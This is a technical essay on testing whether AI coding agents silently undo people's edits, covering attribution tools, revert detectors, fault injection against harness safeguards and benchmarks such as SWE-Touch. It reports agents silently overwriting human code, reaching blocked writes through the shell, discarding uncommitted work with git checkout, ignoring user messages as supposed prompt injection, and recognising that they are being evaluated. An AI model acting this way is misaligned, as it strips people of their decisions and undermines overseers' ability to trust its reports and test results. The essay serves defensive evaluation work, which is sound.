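A model may keep a person's edit in one run and undo it in the next. The tools around it are easier to test because a script can replace the model and attempt a reversal every time, so nobody has to judge the model's intent. The record, the detector and the safeguard need separate tests, because otherwise you can't tell which one failed when a reversal gets through.

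### Check who gets credit for each line

Git AI doesn't say what share of lines it attributes correctly, and there seems to be no published accuracy test of it or of similar tools. The closest test covers whole commits rather than lines. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched over 180 million repositories for agents' commits and checked their detection rules against 495 hand-labelled examples. Their combined methods found 850,157 Claude Code commits, but searching for Anthropic's bot account alone found only 3.3% of them. They couldn't tell how many commits all the methods had missed, because an agent working under a person's name may leave no trace.

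A scripted test doesn't have this problem, because whoever writes the script decides the author of every line. It could work like this:

1. The script sends edits through the agent's real editing tools, so that the hooks run. Each line includes a name such as `agent_017`.
2. It makes other edits in the editor, as the person, with names such as `human_018`. It also deletes some of the agent's lines and keeps a list of them.
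3. It changes a few more lines with `sed`, as the agent.
4. It commits the file and runs a Git operation, such as a rebase.
5. It compares the recorded author of each remaining line with the name in that line, then looks for an entry for each deletion.

Each line contains its author's name, so scoring is simple even when lines move. But the names also make every line unique, whereas real code often repeats lines. The file should therefore include some blank lines and identical closing brackets, whose authors the script has to track separately. Git AI once had a bug that credited the lines between two agent edits to a person.

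| Operation | Case to include | Correct record |
|---|---|---|
| Rebase | Two versions conflict, and the person picks 1 over 5 | She chose the 1 |
| Squash | The branch sets the limit to 5, then the person sets it to 1 | The 1 is hers |
| Stash | She sets aside an uncommitted 1 and brings it back | The 1 is hers |
| Rename | Somebody renames the file with `git mv` | Every line keeps its author |
| Reformatting | The agent runs a formatter that splits her long line in two | Both halves are hers |
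| Shell edit | The agent turns her 1 into a 5 with `sed` | The 5 is the agent's and replaced her 1 |
| Deletion | She deletes `resend_charge`, then squashes the branch | The function's text and her name survive |

Git AI's *Compatibility and Limitations*, an older support table, listed copying and pasting, undo and redo, and restoring an editor checkpoint as actions that could break attribution. Git AI may handle some of these now, but people do them all the time, so they belong in the test too.

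The results should give separate counts for the person's lines that were credited to the agent and the agent's lines that were credited to the person, because only the first error leaves the person's edit unprotected. A total such as "98% correct" would not distinguish the two errors.

A tool can also pass tests of each operation on its own and fail on a combination. Git AI's developers now test it with an "attribution fuzzer", which runs random sequences of these operations. They added it after rewriting the code that had lost some teams' attribution under heavy load. A fuzzer should save each sequence so that a developer can replay the ones that fail.

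Git AI updates its notes shortly after a Git operation, so the script should read the record immediately after the operation and again a second later. The first reading shows what a detector would see if the agent wrote without waiting, and the second shows whether the attribution survived.

Most test runs can replay recorded tool calls, but some should use the newest version of each agent. When Copilot CLI and Codex Desktop changed the names of their tools, tests that replayed old recordings would still have passed while real edits went unrecorded. The test should also follow each line through the team's usual merge into the main branch, including any squash on GitHub's website. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that provenance lost at that stage leaves "a confident but incomplete history".

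### Replay reverts from real projects

To test the detector, you need edits known to undo earlier ones. Git projects contain many, because `git revert` writes "This reverts commit" and the commit's ID into the new commit's message. *Why are Commits Being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) studied two company projects and four open-source ones. Developers had reverted 1–5% of commits, after a median of 1 to 35 days. *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits* (Yan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) found 3,171 reverted commits among 125,241 in ten Java projects, or 2.53%.

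Each revert can become a test case:

1. Restore the project to its state just before the revert, with its full history.
2. Enter the reverted commit in the provenance record as a human edit.
3. Give the detector the revert's changes as an agent's proposal, without the commit message.
4. Check that the detector names the reverted commit, and doesn't just raise an alarm.

The developers may have had good reasons for reverting, since 39% of the reverted commits in Yan and colleagues' data had introduced a defect. This doesn't affect the test, which only checks whether the detector finds the edit that the proposal undoes.

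Yan and colleagues also looked for reverts that aren't labeled with the commit they undo. They counted a commit as reverted if a later one removed exactly the lines it had added to a file and put back exactly the lines it had removed. These cases are useful for testing most detectors, but not one that matches inverse patches, which would find nearly all of them because the labels come from the same comparison.

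Wikipedia's history can provide test cases for reports and other prose. Geiger and Halfaker extracted their reverts with mwreverts, a free library that finds identical versions by their hashes. Labels based on hashes need cleaning, though. According to a comment in *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake* on Phabricator, Wikimedia's issue tracker, the organisation's own data counted page moves as reverts because they add a version with unchanged text. On one page, missing hashes caused three months of edits to be marked as reverted. The commenter suggests using the tags that Wikipedia's software adds to recent reverts instead. The word-tracking results that Flöck and colleagues published can provide cases of partial reverts.

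The test also needs harmless edits to measure false alarms. Someone has to check these by hand, because ordinary commits may also undo earlier work. On Wikipedia, about half of all revisions partly undo an earlier one. Preferably, a second person should check a sample.

### Plant the harder cases

Explicit reverts are easy to detect because they usually undo a whole commit, restore the old text exactly and do nothing else. An agent's reversal is often mixed with work that somebody asked for. Yan and colleagues' matching rule would miss version C because the agent also added logging to the same file.

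In *Quick remedy commits and their impact on mining software repositories*, Wen, Nagy and colleagues (2021) searched 100 Java projects for partial reverts as well as full ones. They found 5,083 full and 958 partial reverts, but compared each commit only with the one just before it. Their rule for partial reverts also allowed no new code, so it would exclude version C too. They describe their counts as underestimates.

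A tester can make harder cases by altering real reverts:

- **Mixed:** Combine the revert with changes from an unrelated commit.
- **Partial:** Keep only some of the revert's changes.
- **Third value:** Replace the restored value with a new one, such as 3 instead of 5.
- **Reinsertion:** Put a deleted function back under another name, with its code reworded.
- **Behavioural:** Undo the edit's effect without touching the person's line, and use a regression test to confirm that the effect has gone.

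Each planted reversal should be paired with a similar edit that preserves the human decision. For example, if a person set the retry limit to 1, the reversal might move the limit to a settings file and change it to 5, while the paired edit moves it but leaves it at 1. A detector that flags both doesn't distinguish reversals from harmless moves.

The detector's developers shouldn't write all the test cases, because they will tend to think of the ones it already handles. They should also adjust its settings on one group of projects and test it on another.

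For a more realistic replay, a tester could run the detector before each edit in the SWE-chat sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. The data has no labels for reversals, so people would have to judge every alert and a random sample of the edits that raised none.

### Calculate precision and recall

Two figures summarise the detector's results. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of reversals that the detector catches:

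```
precision = reversals caught / all alerts
recall    = reversals caught / all reversals
```

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Kind of case | Cases | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit revert | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Revert mixed with other work | 100 | 93 | 93% |
| Partial reversal | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| Third value | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Deleted function under a new name | 50 | 31 | 62% |
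| Behavioural reversal | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| **All reversals** | **450** | **349** | **78%** |
| Harmless edits | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

If every alert on a reversal names the right human edit, recall is 349/450, or 78%, and precision is 349/379, or 92%. Recall would have been 98% in a test with only explicit reverts, which would not have shown that the detector misses nearly all behavioural reversals.

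The 92% precision also depends on almost a third of the test cases being reversals. If only 20 in every 1,000 edits were reversals, as in the earlier example, precision would be about 35%. The 3% false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the share of reversals, so a tester should report it alongside precision.

### Change the file while the agent is working

Fault injection tests the safeguard by causing a problem on purpose to see how the system responds. One script replaces the model and always sends the same tool calls, which read `payments.py` and then try to set the limit to 5. Another script stands in for the person and changes the 5 to a 1 at a chosen moment. The harness, its hooks and the files are real.

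| When the person makes her change | What the safeguard should do |
|---|---|
| Before the agent reads the file | Recognise the reversal and warn, ask or refuse |
| After the agent reads it, before it sends the edit | Reject the edit, or merge it and keep her 1 |
| While a permission question is on her screen | Check the file again after she answers, and reject the edit |
| Between the last check and the write | Stop the write, or report the overwrite and keep a copy of her version |
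| While a shell command is running | Compare the files with an earlier snapshot and report any loss |

The gap between the last check and the write may be shorter than a millisecond, so a script that waits for a fixed time will usually miss it. A developer can build a test version of the harness that pauses in that gap until the person's change is on disk. Otherwise the script has to repeat the run many times with random delays.

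The tester should test each of these moments with every method the agent can use to write to the file, including the editing tool, a whole-file write, `sed`, `git restore`, a Python script and the harness's own undo. Not every combination is possible, since some of these methods never ask for permission. After each run, the script checks whether the 1 is still in the file and whether the harness reported a problem. The safeguard fails if her change is gone and the harness didn't report a problem.

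Some runs should contain no human edit, and in these the write must go through. Otherwise, a harness that refused every write would get a perfect score.

The script should also hide the provenance record and make the detector crash, hang or return nonsense. It should then check whether the edit goes through without a warning.

### What 300 successes prove

Even if the safeguard catches all 300 planted reversals, its true miss rate could still be above zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a formula for complications they haven't seen yet, often called the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 cases.

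You can check this by asking how likely a perfect run would be if the safeguard really missed 1% of reversals:

```
chance of catching one reversal      = 0.99
chance of catching all 300 in a row  = 0.99^300 = about 0.05
```

A higher miss rate would make a perfect run even less likely. The exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives an upper limit of 0.99%, so the shortcut is very close. One miss in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

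The limit applies only to cases like those planted. If only 50 of the 300 are behavioural reversals, the limit for that kind is 6%, even if the safeguard catches all 50.

The cases also have to be independent. Running one case 300 times on a detector that always gives the same answer counts as only one test, and 300 cases from one project may share the same coding style and the same few authors. Ignoring such similarities can change the results. When the analyses in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the analyses allowed for similarities within a project. Planted cases should therefore come from many projects.

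### Compare the tests with real use

Planted cases may not resemble the reversals that agents actually make. Labelled sessions from SWE-chat would show how common each kind of reversal is, and the tester could weight the recall figures accordingly. If half of real reversals were deleted functions coming back, the 62% in the table would matter far more than the 98%. Weighting can't account for kinds of reversal that the tester didn't plant.

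These tests also can't show whether people read the alerts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends measuring what reviewers do and how well they repair code, not just how much of the code has a label. It describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers couldn't reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. When they knew a model had written the code, they checked it more and repaired it better.

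That is encouraging, but those developers were looking at short pieces of code in a laboratory, and someone who gets many alerts a day may just click "allow". With its developers' prior agreement, a team could occasionally plant a reversal in a disposable copy of a project and count how often they approve it.

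## Test the model, alone and combined with the tool safeguards

Testers need to run the real model many times to learn how often it would attempt a reversal and what it would tell the person afterwards, because a scripted test can't show either. In the closest existing test, SWE-Touch, Tan and colleagues changed code while an agent was working on it.

### How SWE-Touch plants an edit

The main tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. Each task has a reference repair and tests that fail until somebody fixes the bug. Tan and colleagues prepared the edits for 200 tasks in three steps:

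1. Three models attempted each task. The lines that their attempts had in common showed which code mattered.
2. A separate agent, running on GPT 5.5, wrote a small edit near those lines that contained a believable mistake. The edits changed seven lines on average.
3. The system tested three versions of the project. The tests had to fail with the planted edit alone, pass with the reference repair alone, and fail with both.

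The last condition means that even a correct repair fails unless the agent also deals with the planted edit. For example, the task in the payments file might be to log each payment with its ID, and the planted edit might delete the line that stores the ID.

The edits for 150 tasks met all three conditions. For another 42, the reference repair no longer fitted the edited file, so nobody could test the combination. The remaining eight tasks had no usable edit, and the agent received only a message.

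During a run, the harness waits until the agent reads or changes the affected code, then applies the edit and adds a message from a simulated user. This happens up to three times. GPT-4o writes the messages, playing a user who sincerely believes the edit is right. The user becomes firmer each time and by the third message insists that the agent stop reverting the edit.

### Results for nine models

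Each model attempted all 200 tasks three times without planted edits and three times with them. The last column gives the share of tasks that a model solved in most runs without edits and still solved in most runs with them.

| Model | Solved without edits | Solved with edits | Change in points | Still solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | 96.0% |
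| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | 83.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | 90.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | 87.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | 81.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | 60.8% |

Average success fell by 7.7 points when edits were introduced. A model's success without edits did not reliably predict how well it handled them. MiniMax M2.7, for example, dropped from third place to eighth. GPT 5.5 had the smallest loss, but may have had an advantage because it also wrote the edits.

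Tan and colleagues also ran each model twice on 25 tasks from each of two harder collections. The average fell by 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro but lost 8 and 10 points respectively on DeepSWE, so their strong results in the table don't extend to every kind of task.

To check whether any interruption would disrupt the agents, Tan and colleagues gave seven of the models small helpful edits, each a step towards the correct repair. These edits changed average success by only 0.1 points, while conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points for the same seven models. The helpful edits arrived once per task and the conflicting ones up to three times, but that difference doesn't explain the gap for every model. In a separate run, a single conflicting edit lowered MiniMax M2.7's success by 12 points.

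Another comparison separated the edit from the message. The figures are changes in points from a run with neither:

| What the agent received | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Silent edit only | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Both | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |

The silent edit lowered success for all four models, but the message alone did no consistent harm. Announcing the edit didn't reliably help. Each figure comes from one run of 200 tasks, so a change of two or three points is four to six tasks and could be chance. These messages told the agent that a wrong edit was right, so the result isn't evidence against notices from the harness. A notice that only gave the old and new values might work better.

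Tan and colleagues found that 63.3% of the failures they audited kept the conflicting code, but the share varied by model. It was above 70% for MiniMax M2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which more often replaced the edit with something else that was wrong.

In a closer look at ten runs per model, including both successes and failures, the agent counteracted the last planted edit in 64 of the 90 runs, kept it or built on it in 25, and did neither in one. GPT 5.5 counteracted the edit in nine of its ten runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 in eight each, and GLM 5.1 in six. The agent still failed the task in 18 of the 64 runs where it counteracted the edit.

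### What a high score rewards

Every conflicting edit in SWE-Touch is wrong, and a run succeeds only if the tests pass, so a successful agent usually has to override someone who has asked it not to. This is a fair test of whether an agent notices a bad edit and repairs the code anyway.

Neither the score nor the labels that Tan and colleagues gave the runs depend on whether the agent tells the user what it is doing. An agent that explains why it is replacing the user's code gets the same label as one that replaces it silently.

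A model can score well through a habit that would be dangerous in a real project. Tan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 typically removed the planted edit with `git checkout` or `git stash` and then rewrote the code. Either command could also remove other uncommitted work from the same file.

In one failed run, on the web framework Django, Claude mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack the agent). It had looked up the line with the bug and found it unchanged, which seemed to confirm that the user's claim to have fixed it was false. Claude ignored the messages and wrote the correct repair, but it left three copies of the user's code below, which undid the repair. Its own check then passed.

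OpenAI's overwriting test has the opposite bias, because it rewards an agent for leaving the user's changes alone. The table shows how four imaginary agents would do on the two tests, assuming that they are otherwise competent and that the overwriting test contains only edits worth keeping:

| How the agent treats human edits | SWE-Touch | Overwriting test | Silent reversals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of them | Fails | Passes | No |
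| Silently replaces any that get in its way | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| Keeps right ones, replaces wrong ones and says so | Passes | Passes | No |
| Keeps right ones, silently replaces wrong ones | Passes | Passes | Yes |

Neither test measures silent reversal, and running both still wouldn't distinguish between the last two agents. OpenAI's newer score also requires the agent to complete the task correctly, but it doesn't measure silent reversal either. To measure it, a grader has to read what the agent told the user.

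### How agents cope with an outdated view

SWE-Touch puts the edit where the agent is about to look, but an agent working from a stale copy has to discover that something changed. In *SyncMind*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by building 24,332 cases from 21 Python projects and comparing seven models on 300 of them. In each case, they rolled one function back to an old version that failed the current tests. The agent had 30 turns to find and repair the mismatch.

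Working alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 28.18% of cases and the two Llama 3.1 models in at most 2.67%. Agents could also ask a simulated colleague who knew the answer, but no model did so in more than 4.86% of its turns. GPT-4o mini solved about 4% of cases alone and 86.33% when given full instructions for making the repair, which is an upper limit on what asking could achieve.

These results are outdated because current models are far stronger. The test also put no human edit at risk, because the agent was supposed to update the old function, which was out of date.

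Newer work compares ways of helping the agent. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, had agents answer 40 questions from documents in a folder. The test system put a false fact in a document, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the true one. The agent's context window still held the false version. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40:

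| What the harness did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Added a line saying that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Made the agent view a diff before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Repaired the context window | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The last row shows Concord, the paper's own system. When a change is small, Concord corrects the old text directly in the context window. If a change is large, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again.

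After a plain notice, GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases in which it reread a file, but it was usually wrong when it didn't. *STALE* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of agents' memory for everyday facts. Models could retrieve an updated fact without acting on it, and the best model scored 55.2%.

Concord's perfect score warrants some caution. The agents answered questions but never edited anything. The prototype noticed only changes made through one patching tool, so it would miss an edit a person typed in an ordinary editor. It also doesn't correct a plan or summary that the agent has already based on the old text.

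*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing an instruction with a tool safeguard. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents worked on the same project at once. In one version, the agents' prompt included an instruction to stay out of each other's way. In another, called STORM, the harness rejected an agent's write if any file the agent had read had since changed.

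With the instruction, the projects passed 65.4% of their tests on average, slightly less than with a single agent. With STORM, they passed 82.5%. The agents often broke the instruction, which caused silent overwrites. STORM agents also left comments explaining their code, so the check may not account for the whole improvement. The overwritten work belonged to other agents, not people.

### The missing experiment

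None of these tests varies both the safeguard and the model's training on human edits. Varying both would require four groups: an ordinary model and one trained on human edits, each tested with and without the safeguard.

The two models should start from the same weights. One would train with a simulated user who edits the files, and the other would train for the same amount on the same tasks without those edits. Comparing two generations of a commercial model wouldn't isolate the effect of the edits, because the developer will have changed much else between them. An outside team could use a model with public weights. Tan and colleagues suggest training on a mixture of helpful, incomplete, ambiguous and conflicting edits, so that the model doesn't automatically accept or revert every edit.

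The planted edits should also be a mixture. Suppose the task is to log each payment with its ID:

| Planted edit | Example | How to check it beforehand | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Changes the retry limit from 5 to 1 | The task can succeed with the edit in place, and a hidden test fails without it | Edit kept |
| Wrong | Deletes the line that stores the payment's ID | Test the same three versions as SWE-Touch | Disclosed override |
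| Neutral | Renames `resp` to `response` | All tests pass with either name | Edit kept |

Most edits should come without a message, as most real ones do. Some should arrive while the agent is working and others between requests. The agent also needs a way to ask questions and get answers. In SWE-Touch, the simulated user writes only when the harness injects an edit, so an agent that stopped to ask would get no direct reply.

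The experimenters then assign each run one of the four outcomes defined earlier (edit kept, disclosed override, silent reversal, or edit kept although it breaks the task). A program can check whether the final files still contain the planted edit, and a person or another model can check whether the agent's replies disclose a reversal. This grader shouldn't know which group a run came from, so the experimenters should first remove any mention of the safeguard from the replies.

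Counting silent reversals isn't enough. The experiment should also record:

- **Task success**, including in runs with no planted edit. These show whether the training has made the model timid or the safeguard gets in the way of ordinary work.
- **Questions asked**, with a separate count of needless ones. Asking about the missing payment ID is useful. Asking about a retry limit with a comment that explains it wastes the person's time.
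- **Cost**, in tokens and in time. In the Concord tests, making the agent view a diff used 60–83% more tokens than doing nothing, depending on the model.

### How many runs it needs

Suppose the ordinary model silently reverses 10% of the right edits and the experimenters want to know whether the safeguard cuts this to 5%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives:

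```
runs per group = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)²
               = 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025
               = about 430
```

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values for the two accepted risks. Four groups need about 1,720 runs, and testing the wrong and neutral edits as thoroughly would triple that.

The cost of testing is manageable, at about $4,300 for 1,720 runs, excluding training. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 506,000 tokens per task in SWE-Touch with planted edits, which is roughly $2.50 a run at its July 2026 list price of $5 per million input tokens. This estimate is rough because output tokens cost more and cached ones may cost less.

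Finer questions need more runs:

| Question | Silent-reversal rates | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does either approach help on its own? | 10% against 5% | About 430 |
| Does adding the other approach help further? | 5% against 2.5% | About 900 |
| Does the safeguard help one model more than the other? | It halves the rate for the ordinary model and does nothing for the trained one | About 1,080 |

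Like the detector tests, these figures assume independent runs. SWE-Touch repeated each task three times, and an agent that reverses an edit once is likely to do it again on the same task. If the correlation between such runs were 0.5, three runs would provide only as much information as one and a half independent runs. Each group in the first row would then need about 860 runs, covering nearly 290 tasks. Using the same tasks in all four groups would recover some of the lost precision.

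### What an interaction would mean

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the safeguard halves the ordinary model's rate of silent reversals from 10% to 5%, and the training does the same. If the two approaches work independently, using both should halve the rate again, to 2.5%. Other results would mean something different:

| Rate with both | What it would suggest |
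|---|---|
| 2.5% | Each approach removes half of what the other leaves |
| 5% | They prevent the same reversals, so one is enough |
| 0.5% | They reinforce each other |
| 7% | One interferes with the other |

Training and the safeguard may reinforce each other, because the safeguard sends the model a warning and a trained model may respond to it better. After a refusal, an ordinary model might write the same change through the shell, while a trained one might submit the logging alone and ask about the limit. The two could also interfere if a badly worded warning drew the model's attention to an edit it would otherwise have left alone, much as the edit history seems to have done in the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues.

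Existing results don't settle which pattern to expect. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the confirmation policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than GPT-6 Astra, which had few unwanted outcomes left to prevent. This suggests the two approaches overlap. But *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that the choice of harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones. For strong models, the same task could lead to harm in one harness but not in another.

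### Which approach should win on each route

An average over all reversals could hide large differences between the ways they happen. The predictions below follow from how each approach works, but nobody has tested the approaches together.

| How the edit gets lost | Tool safeguard | Trained model | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works from a stale copy | Can reject or merge the write | Can't see the edit unless it rereads the file | Safeguard |
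| The agent rewrites the whole file | Can compare every line | Can learn to make smaller edits | Safeguard |
| An old plan or instruction file brings the value back | Can find the match but may not know which source is right | Can learn to notice the conflict and ask | Both together |
| The agent runs `git restore` | Needs a snapshot from before the command | Can learn to check the diff first | Both together |
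| Compaction drops the person's instruction | Keeps its record outside the context window | Has lost the reason | Safeguard |
| The agent "fixes" a value that looks wrong | Can ask or block but can't judge the fix | Can weigh the reason and ask | Both together |
| The agent adds a payment loop in another file | Misses it without a test for that behaviour | May understand what the limit was for | Trained model |
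| An editor bug or undo feature removes the edit | Needs a separate snapshot | Has no part in it | Safeguard |

The first prediction has the most support. Concord did better when it repaired the context window than when it only gave the model a notice, and STORM's write check did better than an instruction. The prediction about the payment loop is the least certain, because it relies on the model connecting a limit in one file with new code in another. Many agents break earlier behaviour that they can't see a test for.

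The experiment should set up each route on purpose. For a stale copy, the harness can change the file just after the agent reads it. For an old plan, the project can contain one that still calls for five retries. This should also make reversals more frequent, so the experiment needs fewer runs. If the safeguard cut the rate on one route from 40% to 20%, about 80 runs per group would be enough to detect the difference. Because these rates are deliberately high, they don't show how common each route is in everyday use.

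### Simulated users

Real people can't take part in thousands of runs, so a model has to play the user in most of them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the user could shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

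This could bias the comparison. The trained model will probably ask more questions, and a cooperative simulator answers them promptly and clearly. A real person may be in a meeting and reply late, or may answer a different question, so the experiment would overstate how well asking works. A simulator that rarely complains could also make reversals look less harmful than they are.

A simulator may also lose track of who made which edit. In one SWE-Touch run, MiniMax M2.7 added the correct repair and the simulated user then claimed to have written it. In another, the simulated user's third message argued against the user's own edit and treated it as the agent's work. An agent can hardly respect the user's decisions if the simulator misattributes them.

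Running the same simulator in all four groups would cancel out some of these errors, but not a bias toward one of the models. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the four tested methods for checking simulators detected the bias.

The experimenters can avoid much of the problem by writing the answers in advance. They planted the edit, so they know whether the user would want to keep it and why. The simulator then only has to match each question to the right answer, or sometimes give no answer. A smaller trial could show whether the results are similar with real developers.

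### Models that recognise a test

The model may also recognise that it is being tested, just as it may recognise in training that the user is simulated. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore didn't treat the low rates of bad behaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

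In the four-group experiment, the trained model is more likely than the untrained one to notice that the edits are planted, because it has already seen many simulated users make edits. If it kept the planted edits only because it recognised them, the training would look more effective than it is. The safeguard would also look less useful, because it would have fewer reversals to catch.

The planted edits should therefore resemble real ones as closely as possible. When OpenAI reran past coding tasks with simulated tools, it measured the resemblance by showing a model pairs of runs and asking which was real. The model picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Experimenters could run the same comparison on planted and real human edits. They should also compare how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested when it encounters each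 kind of edit.

Testing on real work would avoid the problem. With the developers' consent, a team could randomly assign the ordinary or the trained model to each coding session and have the detector record possible reversals without warning anyone. The harness would save a snapshot of every human edit so that the developers could restore anything they lost. It would still block changes that could do immediate harm, such as charging a customer twice. At the end of each day, the developers would mark which of the recorded reversals had undone something they wanted to keep.
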